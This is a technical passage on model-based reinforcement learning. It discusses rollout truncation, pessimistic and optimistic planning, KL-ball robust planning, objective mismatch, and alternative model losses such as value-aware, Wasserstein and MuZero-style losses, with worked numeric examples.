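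The accompanying theorem is much tighter than MBPO's because it compares returns only within the rollout, not over the rest of the run. If the total variation is at most 0.01 on the trusted states, the penalty for 11 rewards at g = 0.99 is about 1.2, while those rewards add up to at most 10.5. The theorem also requires the rollout to stop when either the simulated or the real run would leave the trusted region, but the algorithm checks only the simulated run because the agent can't see the real one.

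The thresholds used in practice are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. In one test on a humanoid robot, fixed thresholds of 300 and 150 both destabilised learning. For two networks with equal variances, a disagreement of 150 means that their mean predictions are about 35 standard deviations apart across all coordinates combined. The total variation distance between such predictions is practically 1. Disagreement therefore ranks states by reliability, but its absolute value does not provide any guarantee.

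MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most of the benchmark tasks and often ended with better policies than SAC. Part of the gain comes from different data, since MACURA's agent added random noise to its actions to explore, while the rival model-based agents acted deterministically. Without the noise, MACURA did substantially worse on the humanoid task. A very low threshold destabilised learning, probably because it made the simulated data too narrow.

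Later work has found limits to this approach. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MBPO's Hopper rollouts of up to 100 steps spread out widely, while MACURA's were more consistent at first but also deteriorated. The paper attributes this to the random choice of network at each step and a stopping rule that checks each step separately. Rollouts from its own method, Infoprop-Dyna, stayed consistent throughout. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) applied MACURA's threshold to MBPO's standard ensemble and found that it still admitted simulated transitions that made the policy worse. One likely reason is that networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

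The idea has nevertheless spread. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* drops the cap on rollout length and stops a rollout only when disagreement passes a chosen quantile of the disagreement on the recorded data. This threshold never exceeds the largest disagreement in that data, because a higher value suggests a state unlike any recorded one. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar rule while training the model. The model predicts many steps ahead, and the training loss excludes every step from the point where the model's uncertainty passes a threshold set during a warm-up phase.

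### Planning over every model that fits the data

An agent that stops its rollouts early still relies on one fitted model, or an ensemble of a few. The likelihood test from earlier gives a more principled set of models to plan with. It keeps each of the N candidate kernels whose likelihood is within the test's margin of the best, and the set contains the true kernel with probability at least 1 − δ. When the data are fixed, the agent plans pessimistically. It scores each policy by its lowest return under any kernel in the set, and picks the policy with the highest score. Uehara and Sun proposed this algorithm, and Wang and colleagues proved a tighter guarantee for it.

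The delivery robot has made 10,000 trips on a familiar route and two on each of 200 much worse ones. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the margin is again 67 nats. If the model class is rich enough, the set contains kernels that give the familiar route any success rate from 60 per cent down to about 54. For a route that happened to work on both trips, the set contains kernels with a success rate of practically zero, because two successes are too little evidence to rule them out. The pessimistic robot therefore takes the familiar route.

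The argument for this guarantee takes four steps. Let pi_hat be the chosen policy and pi' any comparison policy.

1. The true kernel is in the set, so the true return of pi_hat is at least its score.
2. The agent chose the policy with the highest score, so the score of pi_hat is at least the score of pi'.
3. The score of pi' is its return under some kernel Q' in the set, the one in which it does worst.
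4. Therefore J_P(pi') − J_P(pi_hat) ≤ J_P(pi') − J_Q'(pi').

The right-hand side is the difference between the returns of one policy in two environments, so the simulation lemma bounds it by the error of Q' averaged over the real occupancy of pi'. Every kernel in the set has a small Hellinger distance from the true kernel on the recorded data, and extending this to the states and actions that pi' visits requires only that the data cover pi'. The bound does not depend on the coverage ratio of pi_hat, because step 1 requires only that the score of pi_hat not exceed its true return, whether or not the model is accurate in the states pi_hat visits. For the delivery robot, the coverage ratio in the bound falls from 5,200 to 1.04.

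Wang and colleagues' published proof has a faulty step because it chooses the kernel that is worst for pi_hat instead of pi'. Suppose the left route returns 0 and the right route 0.6 under one kernel, while the left returns 1 and the right 0.5 under another. The pessimistic policy, pi_hat, goes right because that route's worst-case return is 0.5, compared with 0 for the left. The second kernel is the worst for going right, but the left route is better under it, which contradicts the inequality in the proof. The theorem still holds, because choosing the worst kernel for pi', as above, repairs the argument.

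The coverage measure C takes a candidate kernel's average squared Hellinger distance from the true kernel and compares its value on the comparison policy's states with its value on the recorded states, at the worst step and for the worst candidate. This is the C in the earlier variance-based bound on the shortfall after K recorded runs. The figures given for that bound left out its constants, which are large. With the proof's constants included, the bound for a deterministic environment is about 6,500 · C · ln(N/δ)/K. With a million candidates and perfect coverage, it falls below 1, the largest possible return, only after about 110,000 runs. Nobody tried to make these constants small, so the number of runs actually needed is probably far lower.

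### Optimism for exploration

An agent that collects its own data can use the same kind of set in the opposite way. Before each run, it picks the policy and the kernel in the set that together give the highest predicted return, and runs that policy. Since the true kernel is in the set, the predicted return is at least the best true return. The regret of the run is therefore at most the predicted return minus the true return of the same policy. This difference again compares one policy in two environments, and the agent is about to collect data from that policy. If the predicted return was too high, the data will be evidence against the chosen kernel.

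What remains is how often the agent can be fooled. The Eluder dimension measures this as the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which some candidate can be nearly right on all the earlier pairs and still clearly wrong on the next. For a table it is at most the number of state-action pairs. Over K runs of H steps with returns between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues bound the total regret by the order of

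√( V · dim · ln(KHN/δ) · ln(KH) ) + dim · ln(KHN/δ) · ln(KH)

where dim is the Eluder dimension and V is the sum of the variances of the returns of the policies tried. If the environment is deterministic, V-type terms drop out and the total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of runs.

In the delivery robot example, the regret comes from trying unfamiliar routes. With the same margin of 67 nats, the optimistic robot gives up on an unfamiliar route only after about 64 failures in a row. What it learns on one route doesn't apply to another, so trying all 200 takes more than 12,000 trips. The general bound for tabular models is much larger. For 100 states and 4 actions, its second term is at least 16 million before logarithmic factors, so it gives no useful limit on the average regret per run until the agent has made more than 16 million runs.

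Optimism and pessimism share two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither algorithm is computationally tractable, since both search over policies and kernels at once. Practical methods therefore use something easier to compute, such as a penalty on the reward where the models in an ensemble disagree. Both algorithms are also vulnerable to misspecification, because the argument for them assumes that the set contains the true kernel.

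In the ramp example, one model is slightly wrong everywhere and the other is wrong only at the turn, and the second has a KL loss lower by 0.00001 nats. With two candidates and δ = 0.05, the margin is 14.8 nats, so on average the set keeps both models, and a pessimistic agent accounts for the weaknesses of both, until there are about 1.5 million transitions. With more data, the test rejects the first model, which is more accurate for the policy at the turn, and the agent no longer guards against the second model's error there.

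### KL balls in robust planning

Robust reinforcement learning starts from a different worry, that the environment in which the agent will act differs from the one that produced the data, as a factory floor differs from a simulator. The agent picks the policy with the best worst-case return over all kernels near a central one. Many papers define "near" by KL divergence. In Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, a kernel P' belongs to the set around a centre Q if

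KL( P'(·|s, a) || Q(·|s, a) ) ≤ r at every state-action pair

The candidate is the first argument of the KL divergence and the centre is the second. This is the same order as in the KL loss if the centre is the learned kernel and the candidate is the true one. The radius r, measured in nats, limits the average extra surprise per transition for a forecaster who believes the centre when the candidate is true.

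In the two-state example, a radius of 0.0101 nats around the learned kernel is just large enough to include the true one, in which the agent never leaves A. It also includes kernels in which the agent leaves with probability up to 0.027, compared with 0.01 in the learned kernel. The worst of these gives A a value of 27, while the learned kernel gives 50 and the true kernel gives 100. At a radius of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, the set includes the kernel that always moves to B at once, and the worst-case value of A falls to 1. In general, once the radius r reaches ln(1/p), where p is the smallest positive probability in the learned kernel, the worst case moves all the probability to the worst next state that the learned kernel can reach.

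Unlike the likelihood-based set, this one is easy to plan with. The worst case at each state-action pair is a separate problem, and it reduces to a search over one number. The expected value of the next state becomes

max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ · ln( average over Q of exp(−V(s')/λ) ) − λ·r ]

which weights bad next states more heavily, and the agent can use it in place of the ordinary average in value iteration. The price is that the adversary may spend the full radius at every pair at once. In the likelihood-based set, all pairs share one total margin.

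How many samples this needs depends strongly on the radius. The paper, from November 2026, assumes that the experimenter can draw the same number of next states from every pair. Ordinary planning needs about as many draws per pair as the earlier tabular method needed per state, roughly a million at g = 0.99 for an accuracy of 1. For a radius of at most 1, Wang, Bastian and colleagues prove that it is enough to multiply this by

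min( exp(2r/p), 1 + 2√r/p, 2/p ) + √r/(1 − g)

With p = 0.01, the factor is about 17 for a radius r of 0.01 and about 300 for a radius of 1. The earlier best bound had a factor of 1/(p·(1 − g)), or 10,000, however small the radius was. The new bound matches the ordinary requirement, up to constants, when r is below both p and (1 − g)².

They also prove lower bounds. For a radius of 1, at least about 270 times the ordinary number of draws is necessary, so robustness to large changes does require many more draws. For a radius of 0.01, the lower bound is close to the ordinary requirement, and nobody knows whether the factor of 17 is necessary. For a radius above 4.6 nats, the requirement falls to about 1/p, or 100 draws per pair, whatever the accuracy, because the agent then only has to find out which next states are possible. When some transitions are extremely rare, the gap between the bounds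 can exceed the maximum given in the paper's summary. With p = 0.00001 and r = 0.01, the paper's detailed cases leave a factor of order 10,000, while the maximum in the summary is of order 1,000.

### Why a small average loss does not put the truth in the ball

A robust plan protects against model error only if the true kernel lies in the ball at every state-action pair, but the KL loss limits only the average divergence. In a reversed version of the earlier ramp example, the turn always fails and the model gives failure a probability of only 0.37. The divergence at the turn is again about 1 nat and the KL loss about 0.001. A ball with a radius of ten times the loss, 0.01 nats, lets the probability of failure rise only to 0.44, so even in the robust planner's worst case the turn succeeds 56 per cent of the time.

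The loss does give some limit at each pair, because no pair can contribute more than the whole average:

KL( P(·|s, a) || Q(·|s, a) ) ≤ L_mu(Q) / mu(s, a)

A KL ball that is certain to contain the true transition kernel must therefore have a larger radius where there are less data. The radius is 1 nat at the turn and infinite at a state-action pair that never occurs in the data. Setting the radius this way still requires the value of the KL loss, which can't be recovered from the measured log-likelihood loss because that also includes the unknown entropy of the true kernel.

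*Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Filippi, Cappé and Garivier, 2011) uses a radius of this kind, a constant divided by the number of visits to the state-action pair, for exploration in environments with finitely many states. It puts the estimated kernel first in the divergence and the candidate second, and this order determines which kernels the set can contain. Suppose all 100 observed transitions from some pair went to X, so the frequency table gives every other next state probability zero. With the candidate first, any kernel that can reach another state has an infinite divergence, so no finite radius admits it. With the estimate first, a kernel that moves to Y with probability 0.01 and otherwise to X has a divergence of only about 0.01 nats. Putting the estimate first does exclude kernels that give zero probability to a transition the agent has seen.

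Filippi and colleagues prefer KL to the L1 distance because an optimistic kernel in an L1 ball can contradict the data by assigning zero probability to a transition that has been observed. An L1 ball also keeps drawing the agent toward transitions that have never happened. If 1,000 visits all led to X and the KL radius is 10/1,000, the KL ball allows an unseen state a probability of at most 0.01, while the L1 ball from Pinsker's inequality allows 0.07. Their regret guarantee is no better than the L1 method's, but the KL version did significantly better in simulations on two standard test problems.

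Putting the candidate kernel first in the divergence is a serious obstacle to robust planning around a frequency table. In the earlier environment with 10,000 pairs, there was a 35 per cent chance that at least one pair's data lacked its rare outcome. The divergence would then be infinite, and the true kernel would lie outside the ball for every finite radius. Smoothing makes the divergence finite, but in the earlier smoothed table it was still 0.069 nats, about seven times the radius in the ramp example.

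## Can a lower loss give a worse policy, and which other losses have been proposed?

The remedies discussed so far all keep the KL loss and change the data, the rollouts or the planning. Other researchers argue that the loss itself is part of the problem, because a model with a higher likelihood does not always lead to a better policy. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training maximises the likelihood of the next state while planning maximises reward, and improving one need not improve the other.

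### Equal likelihood, half the reward

Lambert and colleagues used PETS, a method that fits an ensemble of Gaussian neural networks by maximum likelihood and plans by trying out many action sequences in the model. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 for half cheetah, a simulated running robot. For each model, they compared the planner's reward with the model's log-likelihood on three kinds of data. On expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward, with a lot of scatter. The trend was weaker on data from PETS's own runs, and they found no clear trend on data spread over the whole state space.

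The coverage ratio explains much of this. Data spread over the whole state space consist mostly of states that a good controller never visits, so the model's accuracy in those states has little effect on reward.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that a lower loss can give a worse policy. Lambert and colleagues took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and had a log-likelihood of 4.827 on held-out data from PETS's runs. They then altered only its last layer, about 1 per cent of the parameters, searching for values that lowered the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood. The altered model earned 98, and its likelihood was slightly higher. The planned controls were similar for both models except for a spike at one time step.

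This deliberate search for a bad model shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. It doesn't contradict the bounds on return, because the held-out data came from runs of the original controller and the altered model made the planner act differently. The simulated physics is also deterministic, so the KL divergence of any Gaussian model is infinite, and even a high likelihood guarantees nothing about the return.

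Ordinary training showed a milder version of the problem. On cartpole, the reward from the Gaussian models peaked and then declined, while the validation loss was still falling slowly at 500 epochs (passes through the data). Lambert and colleagues proposed giving more weight to transitions near an expert trajectory, which helped when data were scarce. They note that this is impractical if the best trajectory isn't known in advance. Training only on points very close to the expert trajectory also made the controller fragile.

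### What newer studies find

Recent evidence comes mostly from latent world models that predict an embedding of the next image (a vector computed by a neural network). Many of these models use squared error instead of likelihood as the training loss, so the results concern one-step prediction in general.

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training a released model of this kind for five epochs, with three random seeds. On PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a block to a target, the first epoch cut the one-step error by 32 per cent and raised planning success from 90.0 to 94.4 per cent. The next four epochs cut the error by another 11 per cent, but success stayed about the same. Across the 15 checkpoints from those five epochs, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

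That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if success had kept rising with falling error at the first epoch's rate, the later reduction in error would have added about one percentage point, and Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation can't resolve differences below 4 to 7 points. Their comparison between tasks is stronger evidence. In TwoRoom, where an agent has to find its way through a doorway, further training cut the error by 93 per cent and success fell by 0.7 points, while on PushT it cut the error by 40 per cent and success rose by 4.9 points. They also found that an unchanged model's success rate could vary by up to 26 points between evaluation seeds, so readers should be cautious about any single-run comparison in this literature.

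Two studies from August 2026 found that lower prediction error went with worse planning at long horizons. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three checkpoints on TwoRoom, and the one with the lowest one-step error planned worst. The checkpoints also differed in how many past frames they used, which could explain the result. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), four checkpoints ranked in opposite orders on long-horizon success and prediction accuracy. The paper traces this to the planner's cost, which is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's embedding. When the true distance to the goal exceeds about 120 units, moving further away can reduce this cost. Replacing the cost fixed the problem without retraining, so the prediction loss was not the cause.

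*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added the same planning procedure to two methods with similarly accurate models. Planning improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all tasks but consistently made MR.Q worse. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics in methods that use short model rollouts to compute better targets for value learning. Even perfect rollouts only marginally reduced the amount of real data these methods needed, so no change of model loss could have helped them much.

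The pattern also appears with video models and simulated humans. *World-in-World* (2025) found that visual quality alone does not guarantee task success, and that how well the video responds to the agent's actions matters more. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained robots against simulated humans in highway driving and in handing over objects. Standard measures of realism did not consistently predict how well the robots did. Training against a different distribution of human behaviour sometimes gave better results than training against the test distribution itself. A model with zero error can therefore be worse to train against than an inaccurate one, presumably because learning algorithms don't find the optimal policy even in a perfect simulator.

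### Irrelevant detail

Many of these failures come from poor coverage or poor planning. Even when the data match the policy and the planner is perfect, failures can still occur because the KL loss counts every predictable detail of the next state, whether or not it affects reward. If the next state consists of independent parts, its KL divergence is the unweighted sum of the parts' divergences, however much each part affects reward.

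Suppose a robot stands at a locked door with two buttons. The left button opens the door with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2. Opening the door gives a reward of 1, pressing the right button gives an extra 0.1, and the run ends after one press. A lamp on the wall is on after 90 per cent of presses and affects nothing. The model class is too small to describe everything and contains only the last two models in this table.

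| Kernel | Lamp on | Door opens (left / right) | KL loss | Best button in the model | True return of that button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 | Left | 0.8 |
| Lamp model | 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.193 | Right | 0.3 |
| Door model | 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.368 | Left | 0.8 |

Maximum likelihood selects the lamp model, so the robot presses the wrong button. More data would not help. Collecting data with the learned policy would not help either, because each model's KL loss is the same for every mixture of the two buttons.

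The earlier bounds still hold here, but they are lower for the worse model. The lamp model's estimate of each button's value is off by 0.3, and Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.31 on that error. For the door model the upper bound is 0.43, although the actual error is zero.

A model that assigns a probability of one half to a yes-or-no event loses at most 0.693 nats on that event, however important the event is. The door model would lose 0.736 nats on two such lamps, more than this maximum. A camera image has thousands of details, so training strongly favors using a model's limited capacity on scenery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this objection to latent models trained with pixel reconstruction and a KL term.

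The model's capacity goes to irrelevant detail that has some structure to learn, so the problem is often described, slightly misleadingly, as one of noise. If the lamp came on at random half the time, the entropy floor would rise, but this would not make the door model worse, because a probability of 0.5 for the lamp would be correct. Television static is still a problem for a model that omits the picture altogether. Dann and colleagues compare an environment in which a television plays static with a reduced version that leaves the static out. The reduced version is a poor simulator when judged by the KL divergence between trajectories, but it gives every policy exactly the right return.

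Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured the effect in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 numbers that describe the state have no influence on the task. They evaluated 55 models, most of which they made by adding noise of a chosen size to the true dynamics. Planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total prediction error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers alone. Two models whose total errors differed by only 1 per cent succeeded in 97 and 37 per cent of episodes. The planner used only the relevant numbers, so errors in the other six could not affect its success. The experiment shows how large the effect can be in a world designed to contain it, but it does not measure how common the effect is.

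These objections don't apply if the model class contains the true kernel and there is plenty of data, because the true kernel then has the lowest KL loss and also gives the best policy. The case against the loss depends on the class being misspecified, as it normally is for models of images and robots.

### Value-aware losses

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 46 papers that propose remedies into four families: correcting the distribution of training data, treating model and policy learning as one inference problem, matching value functions, and training the model through the planner itself. Matching value functions is the most common approach. Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues introduced it in 2017 with a loss that penalizes only errors that change a value.

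By the simulation lemma, the error in a policy's return is an average of (P − Q)V, the difference between the expected value of the next state under the true and the learned kernel. The value-aware loss penalises this quantity directly. Since V is unknown, it takes the worst case over a set F of candidate value functions:

VA_mu(Q) = average over (s, a) from mu of [ max over V in F of ( (P − Q)V(s, a) )² ]

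If F contains the model's value function V_Q, and c is the policy's coverage ratio, the simulation lemma and Jensen's inequality give

|J_P(pi) − J_Q(pi)| ≤ g/(1 − g) · √( c · VA_mu(Q) )

This bound uses neither Pinsker's inequality nor the largest possible value. In the two-state example with g = 0.99, it equals the true gap of 49.75 if F contains only V_Q, while the two KL bounds are 702 and 70.5. For the robot at the door, if F consists of functions that depend only on whether the door is open and lie between 0 and 1, the loss is 0.09 for the lamp model and zero for the door model, so it correctly ranks the door model as better.

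The benefit depends on F being small. If F contains every function between 0 and R/(1 − g), the worst case is the total variation times R/(1 − g), and the loss no longer distinguishes important errors from unimportant ones. But a small F may leave out V_Q, and then the bound fails. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the unknown value function the main problem of the approach. IterVAML, a later version of the loss, replaces the maximum over F with the agent's current estimate of V, and alternates between updating the model and that estimate.

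With V fixed, the loss is easy to estimate. IterVAML averages the squared difference between the model's expected value and the value of the observed next state. In expectation, this equals the squared difference between the expected values under the model and the true kernel, plus the variance of V under the true kernel. The variance does not depend on the model Q. In the earlier example, where the next state is worth 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the absolute-difference loss of Vemula and colleagues was lower for a model that always predicts the better state than for the true kernel. With squared differences, the true kernel has the lower expected loss, at 900 against 1,000 for the overconfident model.

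The advantage disappears if the program estimates the model's expected value from a single simulated next state. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that this adds the variance of V under the model to the loss, which favours models with too little randomness. In the example, the true kernel then has a loss of 1,800, against 1,000 for the overconfident one. Because the extra term depends only on the model, a program can draw several simulated next states, estimate the variance and subtract it. The paper's correction is exact for two draws but subtracts too much with more, because averaging k values already divides the extra variance by k.

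Voelcker and colleagues tested the corrected loss on 1,000 random environments with few states, using models that could not represent the environments fully. Models trained with it predicted the value of a fixed policy more accurately than models trained with the uncorrected losses or the KL divergence, except where the environment was nearly deterministic. These conditions should suit a value-aware loss best, since the policy never changed and the reward function was known.

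On seven harder control tasks with humanoid and dog-like robots, they added an auxiliary loss that trains the model to predict the next latent state. For their stochastic models, this loss is a negative log-likelihood. Without such a term, the value-aware loss achieved no more than trivial performance on the humanoid tasks. One reason is that early in training, when the agent has earned few rewards, the value function gives the model almost nothing to learn from.

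### Wasserstein and norm-based losses

If F contains all functions that change by at most M per unit of distance between states, the worst case over F is M times the Wasserstein distance. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that minimising the value-aware loss is then equivalent to minimising the Wasserstein distance. The definition and the bound are

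W(p, q) = max over functions f that change by at most 1 per unit of distance of ( average of f under p − average of f under q )

|J_P(pi) − J_Q(pi)| ≤ g·M/(1 − g) · average over d_P^pi of W( P(·|s, a), Q(·|s, a) )

where M limits how fast V_Q changes. Unlike the KL bound, this one remains useful when the environment is deterministic and the model is slightly off.

The Wasserstein distance does not solve the problem of irrelevant detail by itself. If changing the lamp and changing the door each count as one unit of distance in the locked-door example, the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 for the lamp model and 0.4 for the door model, so minimizing it also selects the wrong model. The equivalence in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* depends on a distance between states that reflects their value. Giving the lamp less than three quarters of the door's weight would be enough here, but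 choosing such weights requires knowing what matters for the task.

Smooth values are also a strong assumption. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* argues that value functions are generally unlikely to have a useful limit M. A robot close to losing its balance may fall after a tiny nudge to its leg and lose all its future reward. Even where M exists, it can be of order 1/(1 − g), which brings back quadratic growth in the horizon. The paper assumes a smooth reward function and a smooth policy instead. Its bound for deterministic environments, like the bound in *On Training in Imagination*, fails if a single step can increase the difference between states too much. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also finds that the smoothness of the learned model is central to errors in multi-step predictions and in values.

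The Wasserstein distance can also be hard to estimate. With only one observed next state per state-action pair, a stochastic model needs adversarial training with a critic, as in the experiments of Dann and colleagues. A deterministic model in a deterministic environment is much simpler, because the Wasserstein distance is then just the distance between the predicted and observed next states.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, study this case. (They are a different group from the Luo and colleagues who wrote the 2022 survey.) Their loss is the average of ‖f(s, a) − s'‖, where f(s, a) is the model's prediction and s' the real next state. The bound is the one above with this distance in place of W. To use data from an old policy, they add a term for the change of policy:

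|J_P(pi) − J_Q(pi)| ≤ g·M/(1 − g) · ( average distance on the old policy's states ) + 2·M·B·u·( g/(1 − g) )²

Here B is the largest norm of any state, and u is the average square root of the KL divergence between the new and old policies' action distributions. The published version leaves M out of the last term, but the units do not match without it.

The loss uses the unsquared distance, which affects which model training selects. Suppose one model is off by 1 centimetre everywhere, and another is exact except for an error of 5 centimetres at one state-action pair in ten. The second model has the better bound because its average distance is 0.5 rather than 1, but least squares would select the first because its average squared distance is 1 rather than 2.5. In experiments on five simulated robot tasks, the squared loss did significantly worse on four. These results don't show which loss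 is better in random environments, where the unsquared distance is biased. If an object lands on the left nine times in ten, the best single prediction under this loss is the left, not the average position.

The distance also depends on how the designer represents the state. Measuring one joint angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies its share of the loss by 57, though nothing about the task has changed. Luo and colleagues therefore offer a second bound that replaces the distance by the difference in V_Q between the predicted and the real next state. That difference is unaffected by any one-to-one relabelling of states. The bound is

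g/(1 − g) · ( average difference ) + u · ( g/(1 − g) )² · ( largest difference )

At g = 0.99, even a policy change of u = 0.01 gives the largest difference about as much weight as the average. Training can estimate an average from samples, but it has no good way to minimise a maximum over all states.

Their framework then optimises the policy and the model together to maximise the predicted return minus the bound. If the model class contains the true kernel and every optimisation succeeds, the real return never decreases from one round to the next. Their practical algorithm drops the constraint on policy change and doesn't use the predicted return to train the model, because doing so could make training unstable.

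### One objective for the model and the policy

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, keep the joint optimisation. They derive a lower bound on the real return and train both the model and the policy to raise it. In the notation used so far, for positive rewards, it is

ln J_P(pi) ≥ ln( 1/(1 − g) ) + average over d_Q^pi of [ ln r(s, a) − KL( Q(·|s, a) || P(·|s, a) ) / (1 − g) ]

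The proof rewrites the average over real runs as an average over simulated runs, weighted by each run's ratio of real to simulated probability, and then uses Jensen's inequality to move the logarithm inside the average. The result holds for every policy and model and needs no coverage ratio. The divergence takes the model as its first argument and averages over simulated states, as in the mirror form of the simulation lemma.

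The model that maximises this bound is generally not the true kernel. Suppose state A gives a reward of 1 and state B gives 0.001. The real agent moves from A to B with probability 0.01 at each step and never returns, and the discount factor g is 0.99. The true return is 50.3. With the true kernel as the model, the bound guarantees a return of 3.2, because the logarithm heavily penalises time spent in B. With a model in which the agent never leaves A, it guarantees 36.6. The ordinary KL loss ranks the two models the other way round, since it is zero for the true kernel and infinite for the one in which the agent never leaves A.

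Eysenbach and colleagues show that the best model makes each run more probable in proportion to its return, and they argue that this optimism helps exploration. The optimistic model alone predicts a return of 100, but the penalty keeps the bound below the true value.

The penalty is hard to estimate because it contains the unknown P. The method trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones and recovers the ratio P/Q from its output, so the guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal. Training resembles that of a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to fool another. The practical algorithm also omits the factor 1 − g by which the bound multiplies ln r at each step, so at g = 0.99 it weights the task reward 100 times more heavily relative to the penalty than the bound does. The algorithm performed about as well as earlier model-based methods,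 and better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

### Predicting only the rewards

MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, goes furthest in ignoring irrelevant detail, since its latent model never has to predict observations. Training replays a recorded sequence of actions in the model and penalises errors in the predicted rewards and values. Jiang analyses a simplified version that predicts only rewards, and gives two counterexamples.

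In the first example, an agent takes two actions. Whatever the first action is, the environment moves to state A or C with equal probability. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. A wrong model always predicts a move to a third state, B, where both actions give a reward of one half. The data come from an agent that acts at random.

The true model simulates its own coin flip, independent of the real one, so its predicted reward is wrong half the time and its average squared error is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 1/2 and has an average squared error of 1/4. The wrong model therefore has the lower loss even with infinite data. The best policy goes left in A and right in C and earns 1, but the wrong model predicts a return of 1/2 for it. Maximum likelihood would reject the wrong model after one transition, because that model gives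 A and C zero probability.

Voelcker and colleagues describe the same variance problem, but their correction does not solve it here. Subtracting the variance of the model's predicted rewards lowers the true model's score to 1/4, which only ties it with the other model. For any sequence of actions fixed in advance, both models predict an average reward of one half, so a loss that replays fixed sequences can't distinguish them. The difference between them matters only to an agent that observes the state before it acts.

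Voelcker and colleagues add that the full MuZero loss can corrupt the value function when the model is stochastic, even if the model is perfect. The loss compares the value of a simulated next state with a target computed from a separately drawn real one. If the next state has a true value of 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the loss is lowest when both possible states are assigned a value of 90. They recommend learning the values with an ordinary loss instead, which compares a state's value with the reward and value that follow that same state, in real or simulated data. Deterministic latent models avoid the problem, and under continuity conditions they can predict the expected value correctly even in a random environment, by moving to a latent state whose value is the average.

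Jiang's second counterexample is the deterministic chain described earlier, where reward prediction can identify the wrong model only from a run that moves right at every step. Each additional step halves the share of random runs that do so, so ten more steps require about 1,000 times as much data.

Maximum likelihood needs a number of samples that grows polynomially in the horizon, provided the coverage ratio over state-action pairs is small. For the policy that always goes right, that ratio is 2. Reward prediction depends instead on the ratio over whole action sequences, which is about a billion for 30 steps. Jiang stresses that the counterexamples are worst cases, and mentions recent work suggesting that the loss may be justified in linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. MuZero's board games are also deterministic, and MuZero collected its data with a policy that kept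 improving, so the sequences that mattered were common in its data.

### The case for keeping KL

The KL loss requires neither a reward function nor a value function, so a single model trained with it gives a return bound for any reward function with values in [0, R] and for every policy that the data cover. A value-aware model has a guarantee only for the value functions in F. If the robot at the door later gets a task that rewards predicting the lamp, the door model is useless, and a new model has to be trained on the transitions. Wang, Fan and Huang tested such a change in their grid world by letting one of the formerly irrelevant numbers decide which goal gave the reward. The ranking of models with the same total error reversed. They also tried to estimate from a learned model which numbers matter, as a practitioner would have to, and report that this did not work well.

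Maximum likelihood also makes training simpler, because its target is fixed and it needs no critic or classifier. With a value-aware loss, the model depends on a value function that depends on the model, so an early mistake in one can persist in the other. The KL loss also does not change with the units of the state, whereas a distance does.

Even Dann and colleagues, who criticise likelihood training, recommend a one-step divergence averaged over the occupancies of relevant policies, typically the expected KL divergence, or a Wasserstein distance in continuous spaces. They reject the weakest criterion, under which a model only has to predict the best achievable return correctly. With several slot machines to choose from, a model could meet that criterion while being arbitrarily wrong about every machine except the best. If the payouts then shifted slightly, the model would not help in choosing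 which machine to try next.
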